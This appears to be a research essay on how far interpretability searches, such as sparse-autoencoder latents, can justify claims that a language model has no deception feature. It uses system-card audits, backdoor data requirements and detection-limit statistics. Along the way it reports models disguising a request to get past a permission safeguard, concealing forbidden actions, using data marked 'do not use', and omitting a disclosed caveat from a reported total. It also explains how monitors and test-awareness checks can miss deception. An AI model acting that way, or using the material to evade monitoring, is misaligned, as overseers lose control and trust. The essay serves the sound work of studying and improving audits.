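The labels in step 2 are a weak basis for choosing latents, because deception-labelled latents often stayed inactive in Secret Agenda. Step 3 is better because it starts from the model's behaviour. The post also warns of a possible regress, in which only a model strong enough to be a threat itself could interpret the subtlest latents.

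Step 5 has two versions. In the first, the developers keep the latents they learned from the base model and check that these still work in the model organisms. This is convenient, but it fails if latents change meaning during later training. In the second, they repeat the whole search on each model organism without using information about how it was trained. This comes closer to measuring the search's sensitivity, although three models are very few and may not resemble a model that became misaligned naturally.

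False alarms limit how many latents the developers can monitor. In the sketch, a high-concern latent ends the session when it fires, and the developers withdraw the model if this happens more than a handful of times. Suppose the model has 10 million sessions and a handful means five. Then $M$ as a whole can raise a false alarm in at most one session in two million. If it contains 200 latents that raise false alarms separately, the limit for each is one session in 400 million.

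A latent for harmful intent would probably fire far more often than that, for example whenever the model writes about Voldemort (the post's example). The developers would have to drop the latent or raise its threshold, and either change would make $M$ less sensitive. According to the post, there may be no set of latents that catches harmful reasoning and rarely fires on anything else.

### How much data a rare feature needs

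Step 6 deals with features that the dictionary has no latent for. The sketch uses backdoors as the hardest case. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in a particular context, and an attacker could plant one by adding examples to the model's training data. Let $B$ be the number of pretraining examples needed to implant a backdoor reliably, and let $L$ be the number of times an SAE must see a feature to learn it. An SAE trained on a fraction $\varphi$ of the pretraining data sees about $\varphi B$ of the examples, so the developers need

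$$\varphi B\ge L,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \varphi\ge\frac{L}{B}$$

With made-up values of $B=1{,}000$ and $L=100$, the developers would have to train the SAE on a tenth of the pretraining data. If $L$ were larger than $B$, one full pass through that data wouldn't be enough. They expect a deliberately designed backdoor to need fewer examples than a naturally occurring flaw. If so, enough data for a dictionary to learn a backdoor's features is also enough for it to learn the features of natural flaws.

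This inequality doesn't include dictionary width. Suppose the pretraining data has 10 trillion tokens and the backdoor's feature is active on 100 tokens in each of the 1,000 examples. The feature is then active on one in 100 million tokens. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionary would need about 100 million alive latents, between eight and nine times as many as the largest dictionary in that study had. If the feature is active on only one token per example, the dictionary would need about 10 billion.

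The argument from backdoors to other flaws also seems weak, because it relies on the number of examples in the pretraining data. During later training, a model might learn to mislead its testers because doing so earns a higher score, even if the pretraining data contains few examples of this. The sketch does not specify whether the dictionary is trained on pretraining data, later data or both.

The author concedes that missing features seem "hard to deal with", especially for backdoors planted through poisoned data, and that ruling them out might take an unreasonable number of samples or latents. This gap is serious because the developers will detect a harmful process that has no latent of its own only if it happens to activate some other latent in $M$.

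### Whether the claim still depends on width

The sketch's claim doesn't specify a dictionary width, but $M$ has to come from a dictionary of some width, and whether the claim is true can depend on which. In the earlier example of a model that sometimes fails tests on purpose, the claim is true with the narrow dictionary if the developers monitor the general deception latent. With the medium dictionary, absorption stops that latent from firing during the failed tests, so the claim is false unless the developers also chose the latent for failing tests. With the wide dictionary, the claim is true only if they found all the specific latents.

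The same sentence about the same model can be true at one dictionary width and false at another. The safety case sketch still depends on width, through its choice of monitored latents.

The sketch's claim is still an improvement because a single case of undetected scheming would refute it, whereas "This dictionary has no deception latent" can remain true however badly the model behaves. Developers can respond to such a case by changing the width, pooling latents from several dictionaries, or switching to linear probes, which the post mentions as an alternative. They don't have to decide which width shows the model's true features, although the author admits that the method probably works well only if a consistent set of directions explains the model's reasoning. If nobody can produce the misbehaviour in a test, however, no such case will be found, and the result depends on width as much as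 before.

### "No deception or secrecy-related features"

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes what the company believed to be the first pre-release audit of a leading language model's internals. It reports that an analysis of how latents changed over training "surfaced no deception or secrecy-related features", but adds in the same sentence that the experiments were "far from airtight" and that the result doesn't conclusively rule out strategic deception.

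The team trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They ran an early snapshot and the final model on several sets of prompts, averaged each latent's activation over all the tokens, and ranked the latents by how much the average had changed. The finding therefore covers only changes in activation between the two. The dictionary may well contain many latents for deception, but this method would not have surfaced any that were equally active in both.

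Averaging over tokens also makes brief signals hard to see. A deception latent that fires at strength 20 on three tokens of a 3,000-token transcript would average 0.02, while a latent that fires at strength 1 on a tenth of the tokens would average 0.1. The published top-ten lists do contain many latents for things that recur throughout a document, such as colons after field names, word fragments and formatting.

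In one misalignment test, which used artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, the team measured activations only on the prompts. That test could not have detected a latent that fires only while the model writes a deceptive reply. The other misalignment tests could have, because the team also measured activations on the replies.

The finding also depends on how the team interpreted the latents. One latent near the top of several lists fires on false statements and made-up terms, and promotes words such as "fake" and "fraud". Anthropic labelled it "fake or suspicious content" and took it as a sign that the model recognises artificial scenarios. That reading is probably right, since the latent became more active on prompts alone, and suppressing it made the model behave worse. But someone who saw only the latent's examples and promoted words could reasonably have classed it as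 related to deception and reported the opposite result.

The comparison did surface several latents for fake and fictional content. This matches a change in behaviour, because over training the model's outputs more often included claims that it was being tested. The method can therefore detect at least one real change. The team doesn't describe a similar check for deception, such as comparing two snapshots of a model trained to deceive.

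Anthropic found no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception, and suspects that recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more salient to it. The support for this comes partly from that negative finding and partly from an experiment. When the team suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, the model mostly became more willing to follow harmful instructions, and seldom pursued misaligned goals of its own.

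### Suppressing the awareness of being tested

In the 2024 sketch's version of this experiment, the developers steer latents related to truth so that the model believes either that it is being tested or that nobody is watching. If it behaves the same way in both conditions, they conclude that it isn't adjusting its behaviour to tests. This negative result is evidence only if the steering worked, so they first check that the latents change what the model treats as true. Even then, according to the post, the model might detect that its activations are unusual.

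Anthropic suppressed ten latents in Sonnet 4.5, most of them concerned with fake or fictional content, along with some other directions, and the model's behaviour changed. In one scenario, the model had to train a content filter, and the available data included 4.1 million samples from users marked "do not use". The unmodified model left those samples out. With the "fake or suspicious content" latent suppressed, the model used them and acknowledged that this violated the policy.

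No version of the experiment raised misbehaviour above the level of two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. This negative finding is better supported than the finding about deception latents, because the intervention clearly had an effect.

The finding still depends on which directions the team suppressed. In a further test on 1,000 replies from the earlier snapshot, the four main latents predicted misbehaviour only weakly among replies that didn't mention being tested. If the model recognises tests mainly through other directions, suppressing these ones would leave most of that recognition in place, and the model might behave worse if it were removed. In a 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

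### Concealment latents that did fire

The April 2026 *Claude Mythos Preview system card* reports a positive finding about early versions of the model, which sometimes took forbidden actions and covered them up. In one case, an automatic safeguard stopped the model from starting a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it by disguising the request. Latents associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning. Anthropic took this to mean that the model was aware of the deception, even where its written reasoning left this unclear. A later card similarly reports that Claude Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive as it carries them out.

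These episodes could serve as positive controls. Nobody planted the misbehaviour, and latents with suitable labels fired, whereas most such latents in Secret Agenda did not. If the same latents stayed inactive in a later model, that would give an auditor some reassurance, but she would also need to know how many of the known cover-ups activated them and how often they fire during innocent work. The analysis covered episodes that had already been discovered, so it can't show how the latents perform on cover-ups that nobody noticed.

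According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card, the SAE is about two thirds of the way through the model, and its training data came from a post-training snapshot of the model. Another page of the summary, *Section 4b*, describes an automated system that monitored samples of post-training transcripts using latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). This is much like the monitoring in the 2024 sketch, but during training instead of deployment.

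### Reading activations as text

Newer cards also use tools other than sparse dictionaries. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used SAE latents along with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and attribution graphs, which trace how internal components influence one another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on a natural language autoencoder. One part of this tool translates an activation into a short text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

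For Opus 5, a Claude-based investigator read these texts for transcripts that other monitoring had flagged as concerning. It looked for cases where the model's internal representations contradicted its stated reasoning or contained information it hadn't expressed. One advantage over the 2024 sketch is that nobody has to list the dangerous concepts beforehand.

In one transcript, the model was checking expenses and found that it would count a receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap, but then reported the total without the note. Although the prompt had not mentioned a grader, the texts for the same tokens included "the grader likely won't care", which a search for the word "deception" would have missed.

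The audit's white-box part lists six recurring themes, including awareness of having made something up and awareness that an action is destructive, but it doesn't claim that anything is absent. Its closest equivalent to a negative finding is about notes that the model left for its future sessions. The texts often described these as "self-preservation", but consistently in the third person, without expressing a desire to survive. Anthropic doesn't consider this concerning in itself but recommends continued monitoring.

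An autoencoder of this kind has no fixed list of latents, so it has no width, but a similar dependence arises in the length and wording of its texts. Take a made-up activation that consists of three perpendicular parts with lengths 5, 3 and 1. A text that conveys the first two perfectly and omits the third leaves

$$\frac{1^2}{5^2+3^2+1^2}=\frac{1}{35}\approx3\%$$

of the activation's squared length unexplained. If the third part is an intention to mislead, leaving it out costs the instrument very little. The text could also describe the same thing as "a lenient grader", "someone who won't check" or "an opportunity to deceive", and a search for one phrase would miss the others. Granularity has become a matter of vocabulary.

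A negative finding would also depend on which transcripts the investigator read. These came largely from an early snapshot of Opus 5. Behavioural monitoring had flagged them, so they probably would not have included deception that looked like good behaviour.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic reports detecting awareness of being tested in fewer than 1% of real conversations, while also detecting it in test transcripts where the model almost never mentioned it. This suggests that the instrument doesn't detect such awareness everywhere, which is some evidence against widespread false alarms. The instrument's sensitivity is still unknown, because nobody knows in how many of the test transcripts the model was really aware of being tested.

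### What the published findings disclose

The clearest negative finding about hidden intentions in the Opus 5 card comes from a review of transcripts. Anthropic had a language model grade 850 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for general strangeness or signs of sandbagging, which means performing badly on purpose so that testers underestimate a model. Eighteen scored above 1 on a ten-point scale, and in 16 of these the tested model had found a way to get extra points and decided not to use it. Anthropic concludes that it generally saw no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results. A grader that reads only text would miss a model that held back without writing about it. Also, 500 of the transcripts came from a version of the model without safeguards.

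The table lists these findings with the details reported for each. The Opus 5.5 entry refers to an outside evaluation by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems.

| Model and finding | Instrument | Layer and width | Search | Positive control | What rests on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.5: no deception or secrecy latents surfaced | SAE | Middle layer; width not given | Latents that changed most during post-training | For awareness of tests, not for deception | Part of the case that there is no evidence of strategic deception |
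| Sonnet 4.5: no more misbehaviour than in two earlier models | Steering with SAE latents and other directions | Latents from the same SAE | Behavioural tests with awareness of testing suppressed | Steering visibly changed behaviour | Awareness of tests explains only part of the model's improvement |
| Opus 5: no absence claim from internals | Natural language autoencoder | Layer not given; has no width | Investigator read flagged transcripts | None described with the results | Six themes for further attention |
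| Opus 5: no sandbagging that affected results | Language model that grades text | Does not apply | 850 transcripts | None described | Trust in the capability tests |
| Opus 5.5: no assessment of alignment properties | Capability tests | Does not apply | Five tasks | Does not apply | Nothing about alignment |

The first row shows what an outsider can and can't check. Anthropic gives the SAE's approximate layer, the stage of training, the search method and the top-ranked latents. It also confirms that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable when the team moved the SAE to other snapshots, though that stability doesn't show that the dictionary captures rare features.

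The description omits the dictionary's width, the sparsity setting and the share of dead latents. The latents' ID numbers go up to 1,016,802, so the dictionary presumably had at least a million latents. But applying the frequency rule requires the number of alive latents, so an outsider can't tell whether the dictionary should have had a latent for a rare kind of deception.

A short description of the search would fix much of this without revealing the model's weights. Developers may have good reasons to withhold some details, but the number of alive latents seems unlikely to help an attacker much, and readers need it to judge how much a missing latent means. The result of a positive control would be even more useful, because readers could use it to judge the search without knowing how the dictionary works.

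METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and examined whether the model speeds up AI research. METR states in its summary that it does not attempt to assess whether the model has or lacks particular alignment properties. Without that sentence, readers might assume that METR had looked for deception and found none.

### Conclusions stated as probabilities

The headline claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are about misalignment and the harm it could cause, and none of them mentions a feature or a latent. One claim is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four narrower arguments support it, based on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way the current models were trained, and the alignment assessment. The conclusion of each argument is worded more weakly, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining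 them into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if they are at least partly independent, but not if the same blind spot affects all four.

For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report instead claims that the expected harm is low. This difference is sensible because tests on ordinary inputs provide much more evidence about a flaw that is always active than about one with a rare trigger. The report also lists as a limitation that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

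A conclusion worded this way doesn't itself depend on dictionary width. But if a search of the model's internals contributes to the estimate, the search's sensitivity still affects how far the estimate should move, and a phrase like "very unlikely" doesn't show how much of the confidence came from the search.

A graded conclusion is at least easy to revise. In its July 2026 card for Opus 5, Anthropic rated overall alignment risk "very low". By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low". In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

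## How to state a negative finding and how far to hedge it

A phrase like "very unlikely" is hard to judge unless the reader knows what the search could have found. The cases so far suggest what a report should disclose, because each depended on a detail that a reader could easily have lacked.

| Case | What was absent | What exposed the problem | Detail a reader needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
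| Claude 3 Sonnet | Latents for about 40% of London boroughs | The model could name them all | Number of alive latents, and how common the concept is in the training text |
| GPT-2 Small | A "make sure" latent | A wider dictionary | Every width searched |
| Gemma 2 2B, spelling | Firing of the S latent on "short" | A linear probe, and zeroing latents | Sensitivity for each kind of case |
| Gemma 2 9B, harmful intent | A single latent that separates harmful prompts | A linear probe | The test, and the results of probes |
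| Gemma 2, Secret Agenda | Firing of four deception-labelled latents during most lies | The rules of the game | How the auditor chose the latents, and the prompts |
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat versions | Base-model directions for "chat-only" latents | A fit to the base model's own activations | The sparsity penalty |
| Artificial data | Most of the planted features | The list of planted features | Results on positive controls |
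| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Deception latents among those that changed most | Nothing so far, but the method has known limits | Layer, width and search method |

The gap in GPT-2 was the only one that another dictionary of the same kind exposed. The others were exposed by evidence from outside the dictionary, such as what the model could say, what a probe could detect or what the researchers had planted. An auditor who checks a clean result by training more dictionaries is using the tool most likely to miss the same features.

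### What a report should state

These cases lead to ten items. The entries below come from a made-up audit of a chat model.

- Concept and test: the model says something it represents as false in order to mislead the user. A latent passes if it fires on at least 90% of such replies and at most 1% of matched honest ones.
- Layers and positions: layers 10, 20 and 30, at every token of the reply.
- Widths and alive latents: 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 latents, of which about 16,000, 57,000 and 170,000 are alive.
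- Sparsity: an average of 50 or 100 active latents per token.
- Training data: 2 billion tokens, a fifth of them from conversations in the model's chat format.
- Seeds: three for each combination of layer, width and sparsity, which makes 54 dictionaries.
- Search method: rank all latents by how well they separate lies from honest replies in half of the examples, then test the best 20 from each dictionary on the other half. Labels play no part.
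- Prompts: 2,000 lies that the model told under instruction, 500 of each of four kinds, and 2,000 honest replies with similar wording.
- Positive controls: 20 model organisms with different planted forms of deception. The same search found 12 of them.
- Kind of absence claimed: dictionary absence.

Suppose no latent passed, and the best one fired on 41% of the lies. The report should cover all 54 dictionaries so that readers can rule out the selective reporting described earlier. It should also state that the test used lies told under instruction. These are easy to label, but the model may produce them differently from lies that nobody asked for.

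### How far a clean search should move an estimate

Let $s$ be the search sensitivity and $c$ the chance of a clean result when the feature is absent. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\frac{1-s}{c}$$

where the odds are a probability divided by the probability of the opposite. Take a prior of 30% that the model has the feature, which gives odds of 0.43, and a search that never raises a false alarm, so that $c=1$. If $s=0.09$, a clean search lowers the odds to 0.39 and the probability to about 28%. If $s=0.9$, the odds fall to 0.043 and the probability to about 4%.

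The value 0.09 comes from Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, on which three of the four dictionary designs did no better than that. Replacing 0.09 with the fourth design's 43% would give a probability of about 20%, though neither figure is an estimate for a real model.

The made-up audit found 12 of its 20 controls, so its best estimate is $s=0.6$, which leaves a 15% probability that the network has the feature despite a clean search. With only 20 controls, the 95% interval for $s$ runs from about 0.36 to 0.81, and that probability could be anywhere from about 22% down to 8%. A report should give $s$ and $c$ with their uncertainty and let readers supply their own prior, since the prior is a judgement they may not share.

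Finding every one of a handful of controls is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives $1-0.05^{1/n}$ as the exact upper limit, at 95% confidence, for the probability of an event that never happened in $n$ trials. By this formula, a search that finds three out of three controls could still have a miss rate as high as 63%. Showing that the miss rate is below 10% takes 29 controls without a miss. These controls need to be fresh, because a team that keeps improving its search on the same model organisms may make it work mainly on them. Anthropic raises this risk of overfitting in its 2024 post on safety cases.

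Setting $c=1$ assumes no false alarms, but false alarms can reverse the effect of a clean result. Suppose the search flags 20% of models that lack the feature, so $c=0.8$, and has a sensitivity of only 0.09. A clean result then raises the probability that the model has the feature from 30% to 33%, because the search flags models without the feature more often than models with it. Measuring $c$ requires models known to lack the feature, and for deception these may be even harder to obtain than models that have it.

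Searching several dictionaries helps less when they tend to miss the same features. Five dictionaries with sensitivity $s=0.5$ all miss a feature about 3% of the time if their errors are independent ($0.5^5\approx0.03$), and 50% of the time if their errors are identical. Partly shared errors can be nearly as bad as identical ones. Suppose 40% of such features are undetectable by any dictionary of this kind, and each dictionary independently finds each of the rest with probability 5/6. Each dictionary's sensitivity is still $0.6\times5/6=0.5$, but all five together miss about 40% of the features. An auditor can measure the overlap by running all five on the same controls and counting the controls that every dictionary misses.

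### Bounding how often the model deceives

A developer may care more about how often the model deceives people than about whether a feature exists. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial records no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. In an audit, the corresponding quantities are $d$, the chance of detecting deception when it occurs in a transcript, and $n$, the number of transcripts.

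If the model deceives in a fraction $r$ of transcripts, each one produces a detection with probability $rd$ (ignoring false alarms). The chance of no detection in $n$ independent transcripts is $(1-rd)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $rd=1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is large. So with 95% confidence,

$$r<\frac{3}{nd}$$

With $d=1$ this is the "rule of three" used in medicine. If a detector that catches one deception in ten finds none in 10,000 transcripts, the bound is $3/(10{,}000\times0.1)=0.3\%$. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day could have up to 3,000 deceptive ones a day. That figure is an upper bound, not an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, the rule can make unobserved side effects seem more common than they are.

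The same paper applies the rule to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age, and an audit should do so too. If only 200 of the 10,000 transcripts show the model working as a coding agent, the bound for that use is 15%. Repetition also weakens the bound. Suppose the transcripts came from 50 scenarios run 200 times each, and the scenario fully determined both whether the model deceived and whether the detector noticed. There would then be only 50 independent observations, and the bound would be about 60%.

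The calculation doesn't work if the model behaves differently when tested. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nearly everybody reports no burglaries, which is good evidence that burglary is rare if people are telling the truth. Transcripts of a model that behaves honestly when it recognises a test are like reports from people who lie about burglaries, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

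If the model recognises 99% of the 10,000 test conversations as tests, only 100 are informative and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 30%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound. Even the 100 help only if they resemble real use. They may not, because the tests a model fails to recognise could be those with the least at stake.

In the second of Anthropic's three safety cases, hypothetical developers try to measure this problem by training a linear probe on the model's activations to distinguish tests from real use. If the probe does badly, the model probably can't tell them apart either. But the post points out that a probe could succeed by using an accidental difference that the model would never exploit, and that asking the model to tell them apart would be too easy a standard for the developers to meet. Transcripts from real use would avoid this difficulty, but an auditor has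 few of them before a release.

### The chemist's "not detected"

Chemists have had to agree on what a negative result means. According to NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, the chemist Lloyd Currie compared eight published definitions of "detection limit" in 1968 and found that, for one simple measurement of radioactivity, they gave limits that differed by a factor of nearly 1,000. Two laboratories could both have reported "not detected" and meant very different things, and the same can happen when two auditors report "no deception feature".

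Currie separated two quantities that people had been confusing. The critical level $L_C$ is the reading above which a chemist declares that the substance is present. The detection limit $L_D$ is the true amount that will reliably produce such a reading. If $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of readings when the substance is absent, the errors are normal with constant spread, and the chemist accepts a 5% risk of each kind of error, then

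$$L_C=1.645\,\sigma_0,\qquad L_D=3.29\,\sigma_0$$

A sample that contains exactly $L_C$ gives a reading below $L_C$ half the time. A technical brief from the Royal Society of Chemistry calls the difference between $L_C$ and $L_D$ fundamental, because $L_C$ concerns an observable signal while $L_D$ concerns a true value that people can only infer.

In the made-up audit, the 90% pass mark corresponds to the critical level. Readers of "no latent passed" learn where the mark was, but not how common or distinct a feature would have to be for the search to find it. The bound on deception is more informative because it serves as a detection limit. With no background, Currie's detection limit is 3.00 counts, because a source that produces three counts on average produces none 5% of the time. The 3 in $3/(nd)$ comes from the same calculation. An auditor could therefore write "deception not detected;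 detection limit 0.3% of conversations", which a chemist would understand.

The DoD Environmental Data Quality Workgroup's *Detection and Quantitation* (2026), a US defence department fact sheet, shows how laboratories report that they did not detect a substance. It accepts a 1% risk of a false positive and a 1% risk of a false negative. In its example, a result counts as a detection at 2 units, but the laboratory can reliably detect only 4 units or more, so it reports a sample with no detection as "less than 4". "Less than 2" would be wrong because the test misses half of the samples that contain 2 units. These limits apply only to one combination of substance, material and method, and even two instruments of the same model may need separate checks. A client can also ask the laboratory to include in each batch a sample spiked with an amount at or just above its limit. Few audits of language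 models include anything comparable.

Chemists still disagree about how to word a negative result. Currie (1995), in *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods including detection and quantification capabilities*, recommends always reporting the estimated value and its uncertainty, rather than "less than $L_D$". He also says that "not detected" does not demonstrate absence. His advice seems better for audits. If a report states that the best latent fired on 41% of the lies, readers can see that it was a partial match, and a later auditor can start from that latent.

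The comparison with chemical analysis fails in some important ways. A chemist can spike a sample with the substance she is looking for, but an auditor has to plant a flaw that may not resemble a natural one. Amounts of a substance also lie on one scale, and larger amounts are easier to detect. The nearest equivalent for deception is frequency, but a common kind of deception can still be missed, because absorption can stop a latent from firing on it even though the latent fires on rarer kinds. Finally, a model may behave differently when it is being tested, while a chemical substance does not.

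### Three versions of the claim

With these figures, "the model has no deception feature" could become any of the following.

- The dictionary claim: "In 54 dictionaries for layers 10, 20 and 30, no latent fired on at least 90% of 1,000 lies told under instruction and at most 1% of matched honest replies. The best fired on 41% of the lies. The same search found planted deception in 12 of 20 test models."
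- The decoder claim: "No linear probe or small neural network trained on activations from any layer separated these lies from honest replies with an AUC above 0.6 on unfamiliar prompts. The same procedure succeeded in 19 of 20 test models that are known to carry the information."
- The behaviour claim: "In conversations like the 10,000 sampled, the model deliberately misleads users less than 0.3% of the time, with 95% confidence. This assumes that our detector catches one case in ten and that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it."

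Each claim would reassure a reader more than the one before it and needs more evidence. But the behaviour claim doesn't imply the decoder claim, since a model could represent lies and still rarely tell them.

The made-up audit supports only the dictionary claim, which requires only the ten items. The decoder claim requires testing every layer and several token positions, with many varied training examples and controls in which the information is present but hard to read. An auditor who runs these tests should expect to find that the information can be decoded, because probes for harmful intent and for some kinds of lie have worked well. She would then have a detector to monitor, which is more useful than a doubtful claim of absence.

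For the behaviour claim, she needs a random sample of the relevant conversations, a value of $d$ measured on cases like the ones she fears, and evidence that the model either doesn't recognise tests or doesn't behave differently when it does. The evidence about tests is the hardest to get. Without it, the assumption should stay in the sentence that states the claim, because people will quote that sentence without its footnotes.

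### How much hedging each view requires

Realists think the model either has the feature or lacks it, so the main hedge they need is a probability. They would report the dictionary widths and seeds in the description of the method, and would accept "the model probably has no such feature" as a headline if the search were sensitive enough. Perspectivists who think all facts about features are relative to a decomposition would name the dictionary in the headline, and would reject the realists' version as incomplete however sensitive the search was. On Massimi's milder view, the dictionary is part of the justification, and the conclusion doesn't need to mention it.

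Pragmatists would hedge about inputs and uses. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk about his team at Google DeepMind, proposes judging interpretability by how well it does on measurable tasks connected to a safety goal. A pragmatist reading the made-up audit would look first at the 12 controls out of 20, and might not care whether the word "feature" appeared.

The strict perspectivist's hedge is the least useful. Adding "according to these 54 dictionaries" can make a sentence true, but the report could still mislead readers who don't know how often such dictionaries miss features. If a report gives only a probability, readers can't check it because they don't know which dictionaries were used. Massimi's approach avoids both problems by stating the result relative to the search, then drawing a conclusion about the model with a probability attached. All of these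 views require the search's sensitivity, and once a report includes it, they differ mostly over which sentence should mention the dictionary.

### Nanda's argument and the replies

More careful wording can't make a search more sensitive. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is on course to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems. He used to think interpretability might, and the usual argument was that a deceptive AI can fake its outputs much more easily than its internal processes. He now thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. One of his main examples is the difficulty of proving a negative. He asks how researchers would know they hadn't missed a deception circuit, and whether they would need to understand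 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough definition of high reliability. Being 99.9% sure that a feature is absent is a slightly different standard, but it gives a sense of how much evidence is needed. If the prior probability that the feature is present is 30% and the search has no false alarms, the search would need a sensitivity of about 99.8% to meet that standard. Demonstrating this sensitivity with 95% confidence would take nearly 1,300 varied controls without a single miss, and AuditBench has only 56 models.

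One reader replied that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever the rest might contain. With dictionaries, this would mean replacing the model's activations with rebuilt ones, so that anything the dictionary lost could no longer affect the output. The proposal is clever because it changes the model to fit the dictionary, but it removes only what the dictionary fails to rebuild. In the study of harmful intent, probes still scored about 0.95 on rebuilt activations, although no single latent captured the concept well. Others objected that existing explanations cover perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they address, and that the exact values of latents could carry information nobody has noticed.

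Another reply was that safety doesn't require a complete list of features, only knowledge of whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. A trend is easier to measure than an absence, but only if the detector's sensitivity $d$ stays constant. If a model deceives in 2% of conversations throughout training while $d$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the detected rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the model appears to be improving. The reader who proposed tracking the trend conceded that this depends on further assumptions and could become a hard problem without them.

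A third reader mentioned a linear-probe detector from Apollo Research with a reported accuracy of 95% to 99%. Nanda answered that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar data from new generations of models. Probes trained on one kind of lie sometimes did worse than chance on another, which supports his view.

He still recommends that auditors combine imperfect methods whose errors are not closely correlated. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes himself as a convert to probes and suggests that developers who get the early stages right can be fairly confident that a system isn't sabotaging them. Suppose behavioural tests catch 80% of deceptive models and a dictionary search catches 30%, with independent errors. If the prior probability that a model is deceptive is 30%, clean behavioural tests lower it to about 8%, and adding a clean search lowers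 it only a little further, to about 6%. But if the model is so good at recognising tests that the behavioural results are worthless, the clean search alone still lowers the probability from 30% to 23%.

### Whether a hedged claim can guide a release

A developer has to decide whether to release the model or hold it back. If the report contains only the claim that "no latent in these 54 dictionaries passed this test", it supports neither choice.

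A relative claim becomes useful once there is a requirement to compare it with. Chemists' detection limits are relative too, and people act on them because someone has separately decided how much of a substance is acceptable. Currie illustrates this with an imagined system that predicts earthquakes from radon. Society first decides how much damage it will tolerate from unpredicted earthquakes. This sets the largest earthquake the system may miss, which determines how sensitive the radon detector must be.

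Suppose a developer will tolerate deliberate deception in at most one conversation in 10,000. The earlier bound of one in 333 is too loose to show that a model meets this limit. The developer would need 300,000 clean transcripts if $d=0.1$, or 60,000 if $d=0.5$. The DoD Environmental Data Quality Workgroup lists four options for a project whose laboratory isn't sensitive enough: improve the method, find another laboratory or method, raise the action limit, or discuss how the remaining uncertainty affects the decision. An AI developer has the same options, but raising the limit after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of having one. If a single occurrence of a flaw could cause a catastrophe, the tolerable rate may be so low that no feasible number of transcripts is enough, and the developer has to rely on other safeguards.

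A similar comparison works for the probability that a feature exists. If she will release the model only when that probability is below 5%, and her prior is 30%, the search needs a sensitivity of at least 0.88 for a clean result to meet her threshold. The made-up audit has a sensitivity of 0.6, so a clean result would only lower the probability to about 15%. The audit could still give her a reason to hold the model back if it found the feature, but it couldn't justify release on its own, and she could have worked that out from the controls before searching the model.
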